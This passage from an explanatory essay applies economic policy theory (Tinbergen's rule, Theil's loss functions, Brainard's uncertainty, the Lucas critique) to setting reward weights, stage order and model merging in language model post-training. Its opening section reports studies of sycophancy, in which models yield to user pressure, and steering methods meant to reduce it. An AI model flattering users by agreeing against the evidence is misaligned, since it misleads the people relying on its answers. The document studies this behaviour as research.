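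Across the four models and four sets of questions, training on both kinds of data improved both behaviours in 9 of 16 cases. Qwen3-8B accounted for three of the seven failures, perhaps because it yielded so rarely to begin with. The behaviours are therefore separable in many settings, but one data set for each goal doesn't guarantee success. In these experiments the evidence always supported the right answer, so a model could have scored well by trusting every reference note. Ma and colleagues did not test whether the trained models would reject a false note.

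Ma and colleagues looked inside the models and found a likely reason for the difficulty. Of the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behaviour on TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 were the same, depending on the model. The directions in which pressure and evidence moved the activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.6, where 1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones. They then tried activation steering after subtracting from each direction the part it shared with the other. The number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36. The gains were modest, and the largest, on Gemma-3-4B, came from a setting without the subtraction. That setting reduced yielding by 10.3 points and raised updating by 6.2 points, or 9.9 when the evidence appeared as the user's opinion.

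Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested a related pair of behaviours by steering Llama-3-8B-Instruct towards disagreement. Before steering, the model agreed more than 90% of the time with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, and with whichever side the user took on questions such as whether cats are better than dogs. Steering reduced the sycophantic agreement by 89%, but it also reduced agreement with correct statements by 14%. A developer who tested only false statements would have missed this side effect, because the model agreed with those less than 6% of the time even before steering.

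## Training in stages: using one instrument more than once

Tinbergen's rule assumes that each instrument is set only once. A government that resets its tax rate every year sets the same instrument many times, and so does a developer who trains a model in several stages. If each setting affects the final outcome differently, one instrument can hit several targets.

Suppose an instrument adds only to a first outcome, and in each period a second outcome rises by half the first outcome's value in the previous period. The target for both outcomes is 1.

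| Period | Setting | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The instrument can't move the second outcome within a single period. Over two periods it can reach both targets, because the first setting has time to affect the second outcome and the later one doesn't. By the end of period 2, each unit of the first setting has added 1 to the first outcome and 0.5 to the second, while each unit of the second setting has added 1 to the first outcome only. These effects, (1, 0.5) and (1, 0), are linearly independent, so the two settings can reach any pair of values. If the first outcome did not affect the second, both effects would be (1, 0), and using the instrument again would not help reach both targets.

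### Reaching, following and holding

Preston (1972), in *Controllability and Optimality in Economic Stabilisation Theory*, gave the general condition, and he published an article on it in 1974. In periods rather than his continuous time, write the economy as

yₜ₊₁ = Myₜ + Azₜ,

where A is the effect matrix and M describes how each period's outcomes carry over into the next. A setting contributes A at the end of its own period, MA one period later and M²A the period after that. With n outcomes, the policymaker can reach any set of values if, and only if, the matrix

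[A, MA, M²A, …, Mⁿ⁻¹A]

has rank n. If A alone has rank n, the larger matrix does too, so a policymaker who passes Tinbergen's static test also passes this one. The reverse is false, as the example shows. Buiter and Gersovitz (1981), in *Issues in Controllability and the Theory of Economic Policy*, likewise concluded that the dynamic conditions are weaker than Tinbergen's.

Using one instrument more than once can also separate outcomes that don't feed into each other, if they fade at different rates. Suppose the instrument adds equally to two outcomes, but half of the first outcome fades each period while the second lasts. Setting the instrument to 2 in the first period and −1 in the second then brings the outcomes to (0, 1), which it could not do in one period.

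Preston assumed that the instruments could take any value and warned that a shorter deadline requires larger settings. In the first example, a policymaker with three periods can set the instrument to 1 in the first period and to zero after that. The outcomes then go from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5) to (1, 1).

They don't stay at (1, 1), however. The second outcome keeps rising as long as the first is above zero. Yuan and Miller (2013), in *Target Controllability and Time Consistency*, list three things a policymaker might want, using definitions from 1965:

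- Point controllability means reaching the targets at a chosen time.
- Path controllability means following a chosen course over a stretch of time.
- Asymptotic controllability means approaching the targets in the long run.

The instrument in the example gives only the first of these for arbitrary targets. A path of ten periods for two outcomes contains twenty targets, but one instrument has only ten settings. In the long run, the outcomes can rest only where the first outcome is zero. For instance, the settings 2 and −2 bring them to (0, 1), where they stay. The resting points form a line, as the outcomes of a single static instrument do.

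Yuan and Miller found the same restriction in a model of a central bank with targets for inflation and output. The bank can reach both targets in the long run only if they are consistent with the economy's long-run relation between inflation and output. A policymaker with too few instruments can therefore use extra periods to hit the targets once, but not to keep arbitrary targets indefinitely.

### When a second stage adds reach

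Training with a KL penalty is a case where repetition gains nothing, at least in the ideal. Suppose a developer trains on reward r₁, takes the resulting model as the new reference model and then trains on r₂ with the same β. Applying the closed formula twice gives

π₂(y) = π_ref(y) × exp((r₁(y) + r₂(y))/β) / Z.

One stage on the sum of the two rewards would have produced the same model, and the order of the stages makes no difference. Splitting the weight of 0.405 on politeness across two stages would still give 60% polite and 56% correct answers. If the developer keeps the original reference model instead, the best model for the second stage doesn't depend on r₁, so ideal training would erase the effect of the first stage. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) describes resetting the reference model between stages as standard practice.

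A second stage can hit more targets only if the first has changed what the instrument does, and in real training it often has. Suppose a model uses a good method for some problem once in 10,000 attempts. If the training algorithm samples responses in groups of eight, only about 0.08% of groups will contain the method, so a reward for it has almost no effect. If fine-tuning on examples first raises the method's share to 10%, about 57% of groups will contain it, and the same reward becomes effective. In the usual sequence, as the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) explains it, fine-tuning makes behaviours available and the later stage changes how the model chooses among them.

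The example answers are themselves an instrument, so this isn't quite one instrument serving as two. Repeating both kinds of training comes closer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, fine-tuned it on a small set of examples, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on that model's best outputs and then applied reinforcement learning once more. The second set of examples could not have existed before the first round of reinforcement learning. Training on documents can also change the effect of later fine-tuning, by creating couplings.

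An early stage can also weaken a later one. *SRFT* (2025) found that fine-tuning after reinforcement learning gave worse results on every benchmark than fine-tuning before it. After reinforcement learning, the model gave nearly the same answer each time, and further fine-tuning soon stopped changing how varied its answers were. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found that in the usual order, with fine-tuning first, reinforcement learning could restore general abilities that fine-tuning had damaged, but not if the fine-tuning had gone on too long.

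The best route may also pass through a state that looks wrong. In the two-period example, the outcomes go through (2, 0), and a policymaker who insisted on getting closer to both targets every period would reject the setting that makes success possible. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) similarly warns that a high score after fine-tuning can be a misleading guide to the score after reinforcement learning. Where the budget allows, a developer choosing between versions of an early stage should compare them after the last stage.

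### Why order can matter

A car can't move sideways, but a driver can move it into the space beside it by alternating between steering and driving. Suppose a robot that can turn on the spot turns left by 6 degrees, drives forward one metre, turns right by 6 degrees and reverses one metre. It faces the same way as before but is about ten centimetres to the left of where it started and half a centimetre further back. The two turns cancel and so do the two drives, and neither instrument, turning or driving, could have moved the robot sideways alone. If it had made both turns first and then both drives, it would have ended where it started.

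Northwestern University's *Controllability of Wheeled Mobile Robots (Part 4 of 4)* counts this sideways movement as a third independent direction, so two instruments control three quantities: the robot's two coordinates and its heading. Small movements produce little sideways shift, because halving both the turn and the drive reduces the shift to about a quarter.

The mathematics of training is similar. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, considers one training step on each of two data sets. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two losses, H₁ and H₂ the matrices that describe how those gradients change as the model's parameters change, and η the step size. The parameters after training on 1 and then 2, minus the parameters after 2 and then 1, are approximately

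η²(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂).

This difference is called a Lie bracket, and the robot's sideways movement is another example of one. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) explains that the difference arises because the second task's update starts from a model that the first has already changed. It adds that the formula covers only algorithms without memory. Many training algorithms carry over information from earlier steps, which can make the effect of order larger.

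A model with a single parameter shows how the effect grows. Task 1 pulls the parameter towards 1, task 2 pulls it towards −1, and it starts at 0. If each stage covers a tenth of the remaining distance, training on task 1 and then task 2 ends at −0.01, and the reverse order ends at 0.01. If each stage covers nine tenths, the results are −0.81 and 0.81. The order therefore makes little difference when the stages are short, but when they are long the last task largely determines the result.

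Sweeney used the bracket to predict which of two orders would give a lower loss on a third data set. For fine-tuning on instructions, the prediction was right 98.1% of the time with one step on each data set and 73.1% with 20 steps. For preference training, the figures were 98.9% and 72.2%. In separate trials on a Llama model, accuracy fell from 81.5% at 20 steps to 65.3% at 50, where guessing would score 50%. Most of the experiments trained only part of the last layer, and real stages run for hundreds or thousands of steps, so a developer can't yet rely on the bracket to plan a whole training run.

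A trainer could go further and deliberately alternate two rewards to reach a combination of behaviours that no fixed mixture of them gives. The robot shows that this is possible in principle. In the experiments, Sweeney chooses between orders but doesn't attempt this. It would fail under ideal KL training because the rewards simply add up.

### How much order has mattered in experiments

*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, using GRPO on about 5,000 problems from each subject. The table shows accuracy on tests of each subject. The two three-subject orders in the table are the best and worst on average, so a typical pair of orders would differ less.

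| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| That subject only | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% |
| Mathematics, then science | 83.3% | 40.8% | – |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8% | 25.4% | – |
| Logic, mathematics, science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Science, mathematics, logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% |
| All three mixed together | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% |

Forgetting explains part of this. The science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4% when training on mathematics followed. But in the worst order, logic came last, so no later stage could have undone it, and it still reached only 63.8%, compared with 88.1% when the model trained on logic alone. The earlier stages must have made logic harder to learn. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* reports both forgetting and this second problem, which it calls rigidity, in training on conversation and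 mathematics.

The distinction matters for a claim in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026). In small image-recognition networks, the amount of a first task that a network forgot was almost perfectly rank-correlated (0.96 to 1.00) with the difference between the two training orders. Kwapong acknowledges that this is nearly true by construction, because a task learned last normally ends near its own best result. That condition fails in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, where the model forgot no mathematics when science followed, yet its mathematics score still differed by 5.5 points between the two orders.

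Measuring beforehand how the subjects affect each other can help in choosing their order. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) did this for a four-billion-parameter model that learned social tasks such as bargaining and arranging meetings. The order based on these measurements gave an average score of 0.627, compared with 0.584 for a random order and 0.562 for an order chosen to make the interference worse. The best order for one model may not suit the next, however. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) changed the order its predecessor had used and concluded that the right one depends on the model's behaviour.

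The order of training stages is a weak substitute for an instrument in Tinbergen's sense. A reward weight can take any value in a range, but three stages can be run in only six orders, which give at most six outcomes if the settings within each stage are fixed. None of the six is likely to hit a developer's exact targets. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, mixing the subjects averaged 71.9%, against 69.3% for the best order, and the proportions of a mixture can be adjusted continuously.

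### Later stages that undo earlier ones

The most severe example of forgetting comes from *ACLArena* (2026), which trained a model on mathematics, web search, e-commerce and following instructions, in that order. The e-commerce stage cut the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition from 23.3 to 6.0 and its score on a set of factual search questions from 45.2 to 14.6. The last stage raised the search score to 33.5 although it was meant to teach instruction following, so the e-commerce stage had probably suppressed much of the search ability rather than destroyed it.

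Losses can also be mild. In *CARE-RL* (2026), reinforcement learning on instruction-following raised a model's score from 28.7 to 38.6. The score fell to 36.9 after a stage on conversation and to 36.7 after one on mathematics, so the later stages erased about a fifth of the gain.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning in stages causes less forgetting than fine-tuning in stages. When a developer fine-tunes on new example answers, the old ones disappear from the data, whereas in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own responses, which can still reflect what it learned before. Forgetting is still likely when the prompts are similar and the new reward sharply conflicts with an old one, such as a reward for brevity after one for detailed reasoning. This exception matters for exact targets. To reduce the overlap between prompts, the developers removed mathematics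 and programming prompts from the stage that trained on human preferences.

Kwapong tested whether a developer could predict forgetting early, without the first task's data. He stored a short summary of each network when the first task ended and calculated the bracket during roughly the first 5% of training on the second. When forgetting was slow, the bracket ranked the runs by eventual forgetting with correlations of 0.70 to 0.81, compared with 0.33 to 0.58 for a standard measure. The method failed when the network had only half learned the first task, and was no better than the standard measure when forgetting was fast. The networks had at most a few hundred thousand parameters, so the method still needs testing on language models.

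### Targets at release and afterwards

A model's parameters stay fixed when training stops, whereas an economy keeps moving even when the government leaves its instruments alone, which is why (1, 1) turned into (1, 1.5). A developer who reaches the targets at the end of the last stage therefore doesn't have to work to hold them, so the weakest of the three kinds of control, reaching a point once, is enough for release. The intermediate stages also do less harm in training, because nobody needs to use a half-trained model, while a country's citizens have to live through (2, 0).

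Buiter and Gersovitz argued that reaching a state can be valuable to a government even if it can't maintain that state. The argument is stronger for a model that nobody will train again. But many models do get more training, either from their developer or from customers who fine-tune them. The insecure-code experiments showed that such training can undo good behaviour a model has learned.

The developer can protect a target during their own updates by keeping its reward or some of its examples in every later stage, which uses an instrument each time, and by measuring the target again at the end. The developer has no such control over what customers do with a model whose parameters can be downloaded, so a target met at release may not stay met for long.

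## Choosing a compromise when instruments are too few or their effects uncertain

A developer who has too few independent instruments has to miss at least one target. Tinbergen's rule doesn't help to choose which, because it covers only hitting targets exactly. Henri Theil, another Dutch economist, dealt with that choice in the 1950s. In his solution, as Acocella and colleagues describe it, the policymaker writes down a loss, a number that grows as outcomes move away from their targets, and picks the instrument settings that make it smallest.

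### A loss instead of fixed targets

Suppose a developer can change only the courtesy weight from the earlier example. Each unit raises politeness by 1 and answer length by 0.5, and the targets are again (1, 0). If each miss costs its square and both targets matter equally, the loss at a setting z is

(z − 1)² + (0.5z)².

The loss is smallest at z = 0.8, where it is 0.20. Politeness then rises by 0.8 and length by 0.4, so the developer misses the politeness target by 0.2 and the length target by 0.4. Setting z = 1 would hit the politeness target exactly, but the length miss would raise the loss to 0.25.

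The compromise depends on how much each target matters. In the table, the developer multiplies the squared miss on length by a weight before adding it to the total.

| Multiplier on length | Best setting | Rise in politeness | Rise in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

"Equally" also depends on the units. A developer who counted length in tens of tokens instead of hundreds and kept the multiplier at 1 would get a best setting of 0.04, which hardly changes the model.

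If effects are linear and losses are squared, a best setting always exists, however few instruments there are. But the developer is no longer guaranteed to hit the targets, and "60% polite" becomes a value to stay close to. The rank condition still determines whether the developer can hit the targets exactly for every choice of target values.

Theil also objected to fixing target values in advance, since they may not be the best attainable. A loss function avoids this problem only if it reflects what the policymaker wants. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, who had earlier proposed maximising a social preference function, planned to derive it from interviews with policymakers. Theil also included the instruments in the loss function, so that a policymaker could account for the drawbacks of using them. The KL penalty has a similar role in training.

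### Weighted rewards and the Pareto front

A model is Pareto optimal if no attainable model does better on one measure without doing worse on another. The results of all such models form the Pareto front. If the example measures how close politeness and length are to their targets, every setting from 0 to 1 gives a result on the front, because raising the setting within that range moves politeness closer to its target and length further from its own. Moving outside that range takes both further from their targets.

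Most developers maximise a weighted sum of rewards instead of minimising a squared loss. The sum has no target level, so more of a rewarded quality always counts as better. With a weight of 1 on politeness and −1 on length, each unit of the instrument in the example adds 0.5 to the sum, so the developer would keep raising it without limit. In real training, the KL penalty and diminishing effects determine where the increase stops.

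Changing the weights can trace the whole front if the attainable results form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between two attainable results is also attainable. This holds for average rewards when training can set every probability freely, because a model that responds like one model half the time and like another the other half has average rewards halfway between theirs. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that when policies can be random in this way, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum.

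Without a KL penalty, some weights leave many models tied for best, and training may pick any of them. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, show that with a KL penalty each set of weights has one best model, and changing the weights moves it continuously along the whole front. This front is for rewards with the penalty subtracted, so it differs from the front for the raw rewards.

Maximizing a weighted sum can miss parts of the Pareto front when the developer can't mix results freely, such as when every user must get the same fixed answer. In Vamplew and colleagues' argument, the balanced answer scores 4 on both politeness and brevity, and the other two score (10, 0) and (0, 10). Whatever the weights, at least one of those two has a higher weighted sum than the balanced answer. A developer can select the balanced answer with a Tchebycheff rule, which picks the answer whose largest weighted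 shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. With an ideal of (10, 10) and both weights set to 1, the largest shortfall is 6 for the balanced answer and 10 for each of the others.

This gap in the front doesn't always matter. *Harmony Harness* (2026) applied a Tchebycheff rule to agent harnesses, the software through which a model uses tools and carries out tasks. On one benchmark, the front had only two harnesses in early rounds, and by the last round a single harness was best on both measures. In an experiment on reducing bias, *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) found similar fronts with a weighted sum and with a method that doesn't need convexity, although the weighted sum required more extensive searching.

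The alternatives also have problems. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found that a smooth version of the Tchebycheff rule handled non-convex fronts better than weighted sums did, but still had trouble when the front also had breaks. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried several nonlinear ways of combining rewards that could in theory reach the regions that weighted sums miss, but they failed in practice, in one case because the training signal became too noisy.

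### Finding a useful set of weights

Even when weights can reach the whole front, evenly spaced weights may not give evenly spaced results. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equally often, one reward gives 10 points to A, the other gives 10 points to B, and β is 1. If the two weights add up to 1, setting the first reward's weight to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 produces A about 0%, 0.7%, 50%, 99.3% or 100% of the time. To get A 25% or 75% of the time, the developer needs to set that weight to about 0.445 or 0.555.

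Jiang and colleagues show mathematically that, for a single prompt, the model moves along the front at a speed roughly proportional to the variance of the difference between the two rewards across its own responses. The weight therefore has little effect near 0% or 100%, just as a reward has little effect when almost every response already earns it.

Their method trains models at evenly spaced weights, measures the gaps between neighbouring results, and adjusts the weights to make the gaps more even. They tested it on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, with one reward for the quality of summaries and another for their factual accuracy. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap was on average 5.9 times the smallest. Their method reduced this ratio to 2.9, though with a standard deviation of 5.4 across batches of test prompts. A steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps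 divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30.

A developer may also want a few models that between them suit many users. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, observe that a model trained for one set of weights is often nearly as good for others, so their algorithm trains a new model only when it can't show that an existing one is good enough. They also prove an upper limit on how many models are needed, but it grows quickly with the number of rewards. With fairly tight tolerances (0.1 and 0.01 in their formula), the limit is about 560 models for two rewards and more than 230,000 for three. These are worst cases, and in the experiments their search needed far fewer models than a full grid of weights.

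Kim and colleagues point out that users can't easily choose weights without seeing the results. Someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may find that weights of 0.75 and 0.25 produce a model they didn't want. The multipliers in Theil's squared loss are also hard to choose before seeing the resulting compromise.

### Instruments that work after training

A developer can sometimes avoid a compromise by adding an instrument. In 2023 Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed rewarded soups, in which the developer trains a separate copy of a model on each reward and averages the copies' parameters. Each copy's share of the average is an instrument the developer can change without retraining. Like the shares of k data sources, the shares of k copies provide at most k − 1 instruments.

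Averaging parameters doesn't necessarily average behaviour. Jiang and colleagues compared this method with training separate models at evenly spaced weights, and the results were mixed. They scored each set of models by the size of the region of outcomes that at least one model in the set matches or beats, so higher is better. In the summarisation experiment, the soups scored 0.75 and the separately trained models 3.76. In a simple treasure-hunting game, scored on a different scale, the soups did better, with 3.10 against 1.83, but their results still lay off the front. The summarisation result comes from one small model and doesn't show that soups would fail with larger ones.

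Liang and colleagues mix the models' probabilities instead of their parameters. For two models with shares a and 1 − a, the mixed probability of a response is proportional to

π₁(y)ᵃ × π₂(y)¹⁻ᵃ.

If A and B are the only possible answers, and one model gives A 80% of the time and the other 40%, mixing them in equal shares gives A 62% of the time. When both models are the ideal results of training with the same reference model and β, the mixture is exactly the model that training on the weighted sum a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₂ would have produced. In this ideal case, mixing models can't produce any behaviour that training on mixed rewards couldn't, but it lets the developer, or even a user, choose the weight a after training.

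The PRISM method trains one version of the model for each reward, plus a "negative" version that learns what responses look like when they fail on any reward. All versions share one network and differ only in a learned prefix, which works like a prompt. To choose each token, the method adds up the reward versions' weighted scores and subtracts the negative version's. Combining scores token by token only approximates the formula for whole responses.

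PRISM gave better results than training on combined rewards, but the gain varied greatly. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B gave answers that were both correct and in the required format 28.3% of the time with PRISM, compared with 9.6% with the best of three other methods. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the figures were 28.6% and 27.5%. If ideal mixing makes no new results achievable, these gains must come from how well the training works in practice. Liang and colleagues attribute them to less conflict between rewards within each update.

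They also changed the mixing weights after training, on a task where the model calls software tools, with rewards for correctness, format and length. In each test, one reward had a weight of 0.55 and the other two had 0.25. Each measure was highest when its own reward had the largest weight, and the best score for correct calls was 31.5%. But their main experiment scored 31.1% on the same problems, so the weight on correctness may have little effect over this range. Three settings are also too few to show whether a user could hit separate targets.

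*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) is closer to Theil's problem of deciding which misses matter. It borrows the idea of satisficing from Herbert Simon, who argued that people often pursue one main goal and only require the others to be good enough. In an initial test, a GPT-4 judge rated more than 90% of responses harmless if they scored at least −12 on a harmlessness scale from −36 to 0. A developer might therefore set a floor at −12 instead of continuing to trade helpfulness for a higher score.

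The method applies such floors while the model writes, instead of building them in during training. At each token, it estimates how the response would score if the model continued from each candidate token, then uses a local approximation to calculate a weight for each floor. This resembles solving a new effect matrix for every token. When the main goal was helpfulness, with a floor on harmlessness, the method beat the best earlier one by 22.3% on a measure of how often GPT-4 judged its answers at least as helpful as those they were compared with. The floors can differ between users, but estimating the scores slows each answer.

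System prompts, such as the one OpenAI changed to make GPT-4o less flattering, are an instrument of this kind that takes less effort to adjust. But a prompt that makes answers politer and longer in the same ratio as the courtesy weight does would not add an independent instrument.

### Uncertain effects

So far we have assumed that the developer knows what each instrument does. Theil also considered uncertainty, and found that, with a squared loss, some kinds don't change the best setting. *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty* (Martin, 1999) explains this principle, called certainty equivalence. If random events only add to the outcome, the policymaker should act on the average forecast as though it were certain, because no setting of the instrument changes the losses those events cause.

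The American economist William Brainard showed in 1967 that uncertainty about an instrument's effect is different, because a larger setting magnifies the error. Suppose one unit of an instrument raises politeness by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the target is a rise of 1. The expected loss at a setting z is the squared average miss plus the variance:

(z − 1)² + (0.5z)².

This is the same formula as in the first example, with the uncertainty in place of the unwanted effect on length, so the best setting is again 0.8 and the expected loss is 0.20. In Martin's general version, the policymaker should aim to close a fraction 1/(1 + v²) of the gap, where v is the standard deviation of the effect divided by its mean. That fraction is 80% when v is 0.5 and 50% when v is 1.

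Suppose the developer has a second instrument with the same average effect and standard deviation, and the errors in the two effects are independent. The best choice is to set both at 0.44, which aims for 89% of the target. The expected loss falls from 0.20 to 0.11, because when one instrument has a weaker effect than expected, the other often has a normal or strong one. With ten such instruments, the loss would be 0.02.

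Having more instruments than targets is therefore useful, whereas in Tinbergen's linear model without limits the extra ones are redundant. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, concluded that a policymaker should in general use every instrument even for a single target. Tobin compared this with an investor who spreads money over several risky assets. As with investments, the benefit depends on how the errors in the estimated effects are related. If both effects were always wrong by the same proportion, a second instrument would leave the loss at 0.20. A developer who estimates the effects of two reward weights from the same small model could easily make such errors.

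Brainard's result is also a reason to avoid large settings whose effects nearly cancel, such as those needed to separate highly correlated rewards. Independent errors in those effects still add to the variance of the outcome, even when the average effects cancel.

Martin also studied what happens when the policymaker acts repeatedly. In his model of inflation, any part of a shock that policy doesn't offset can persist, and if v is 0.5, the central bank removes 80% of the remaining gap in each period. A gap of 1 shrinks to 0.2 and then to 0.04. This assumes that the effect varies independently from one period to the next. A developer's problem may be easier, because one run is enough to measure an effect that is unknown but fixed. If a setting of 0.8 raises politeness by 0.6, the effect is 0.75 per unit, and a setting of 1.33 should hit the target of 1. Caution is then most valuable when the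 developer can do only one run.

A smaller change is not always safer. Martin discusses cases where stronger action is best, which can happen when errors in an instrument's estimated effect are correlated with other unexpected changes in the target. Suppose an instrument works especially well in the runs where politeness would otherwise have fallen. If the covariance between its effect and the other changes in politeness is −0.3, the best setting in the example rises from 0.8 to 1.04.

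### When a new policy changes the effects

Brainard's policymaker knows a policy's average effect and how much it varies. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that past data may not provide even this information. The equations in an economic model describe how people decide to spend, invest and set prices. These decisions depend on what people expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the equations.

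His best-known example concerns inflation and output. Suppose that output rises half a percent above its normal level for each percentage point of inflation above what people expected. Inflation has averaged 2%, and everyone expects 2%, so in years when it happened to reach 4%, output was 1% above normal. An economist who sees these data might advise the government to keep inflation at 4% permanently, but the extra output disappears once people expect 4%.

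Lucas granted that such models often forecast the next few months well, because forecasters keep adjusting them as the data drift. But this success doesn't show that the models can predict the results of a different policy. Even short-term forecasts can fail when a policy changes expectations immediately. For example, if a government announces a temporary income tax, people cut their spending less than they would for a permanent one, because they don't expect their income to stay low.

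He thought economists could still evaluate policies by comparing rules that the public knows and understands, and by estimating how people's behaviour depends on the rule. Policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must, he wrote, take them "into their confidence".

Acocella and colleagues describe a later reply that goes back to counting instruments. Economists began to treat the public as another player with its own targets and instruments, and included its reaction in the model. In this setting, expectations don't by themselves take away the policymaker's control, and they can even help. If people believe an announcement about next year's interest rate, they change their behaviour this year, so one instrument can have separate effects at different dates. A patient policymaker who makes credible announcements may therefore reach more targets than they have instruments.

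Such promises can be hard to keep. Yuan and Miller show that a policymaker with as many instruments as targets has no reason to abandon an announced plan later. With fewer instruments, the plan that looked best at the start may no longer look best once people have acted on it, which also makes the policymaker's announcements less credible.

### Effects measured on another model

The closest counterpart in training arises when a developer measures the effects of reward weights on a small run or on last year's model, then uses the results to set the weights for the next model. It doesn't require the model to anticipate anything. In the ideal case, the effect matrix consists of covariances among the reference model's responses, so it changes when the reference model does.

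The two reference models in the discussion of floors had the same average scores for politeness and correctness, so a developer could not tell them apart from those averages alone. But the two weights that give 60% polite and 50% correct answers with the first model would give 70% polite and 32% correct answers with the second, whose correct answers are usually curt. This is similar to Lucas's point about forecasts, since a good description of current behaviour may be little help in predicting the response to a change.

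The economists' reply doesn't carry over directly, because it relies on people who understand announcements. Lucas's own remedy carries over better. A developer can study how the effects depend on the model instead of assuming they are constant.

Liang and colleagues' results allow a small test, although they didn't design the experiment for this purpose. They trained three models on the same science questions with the same plain sum of rewards. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

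| Model | GPQA: required format | GPQA: correct answers | ScienceQA: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | +17.0 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | +40.2 | +0.7 | +2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | +40.0 | −4.0 | +1.8 |

The effect on format was always positive, but it was more than twice as large for the two Qwen models as for the DeepSeek model. Accuracy on GPQA hardly changed for two models and fell for the third. That fall could be due to chance, since GPQA's main set has only 448 questions and a single score has a margin of error of about four points. On ScienceQA, an easier test, accuracy rose for all three.

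A developer can use Brainard's formula to turn such differences into a rough rule for a fourth model. The effect on format has a mean of 32 points and a standard deviation of 13, so v is about 0.41 and the developer should aim for about 85% of the change they want. For accuracy on GPQA, the standard deviation is twice the mean, so they should aim for less than a fifth. Three models are far too few to make these figures reliable, and sampling error accounts for part of the spread in accuracy. But the figures illustrate that a developer may be able to transfer one row of an effect matrix to a new model but not another row.

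Studies of other kinds of training and control also have mixed results. Mukherjee and colleagues' predictions carried over to new models better for sycophancy than for unsafe advice, and some of the side effects that Siu and colleagues measured changed sign between models. Huang and colleagues predicted more accurately when they used responses from the model they were about to train.

These comparisons between models don't directly measure how well a small run predicts a larger run of the same recipe, but they are a reason to estimate effects on the new model itself where possible. If the developer can use only old measurements, the spread of effects across earlier models is a better guide to the uncertainty than the sampling error from any one of them.
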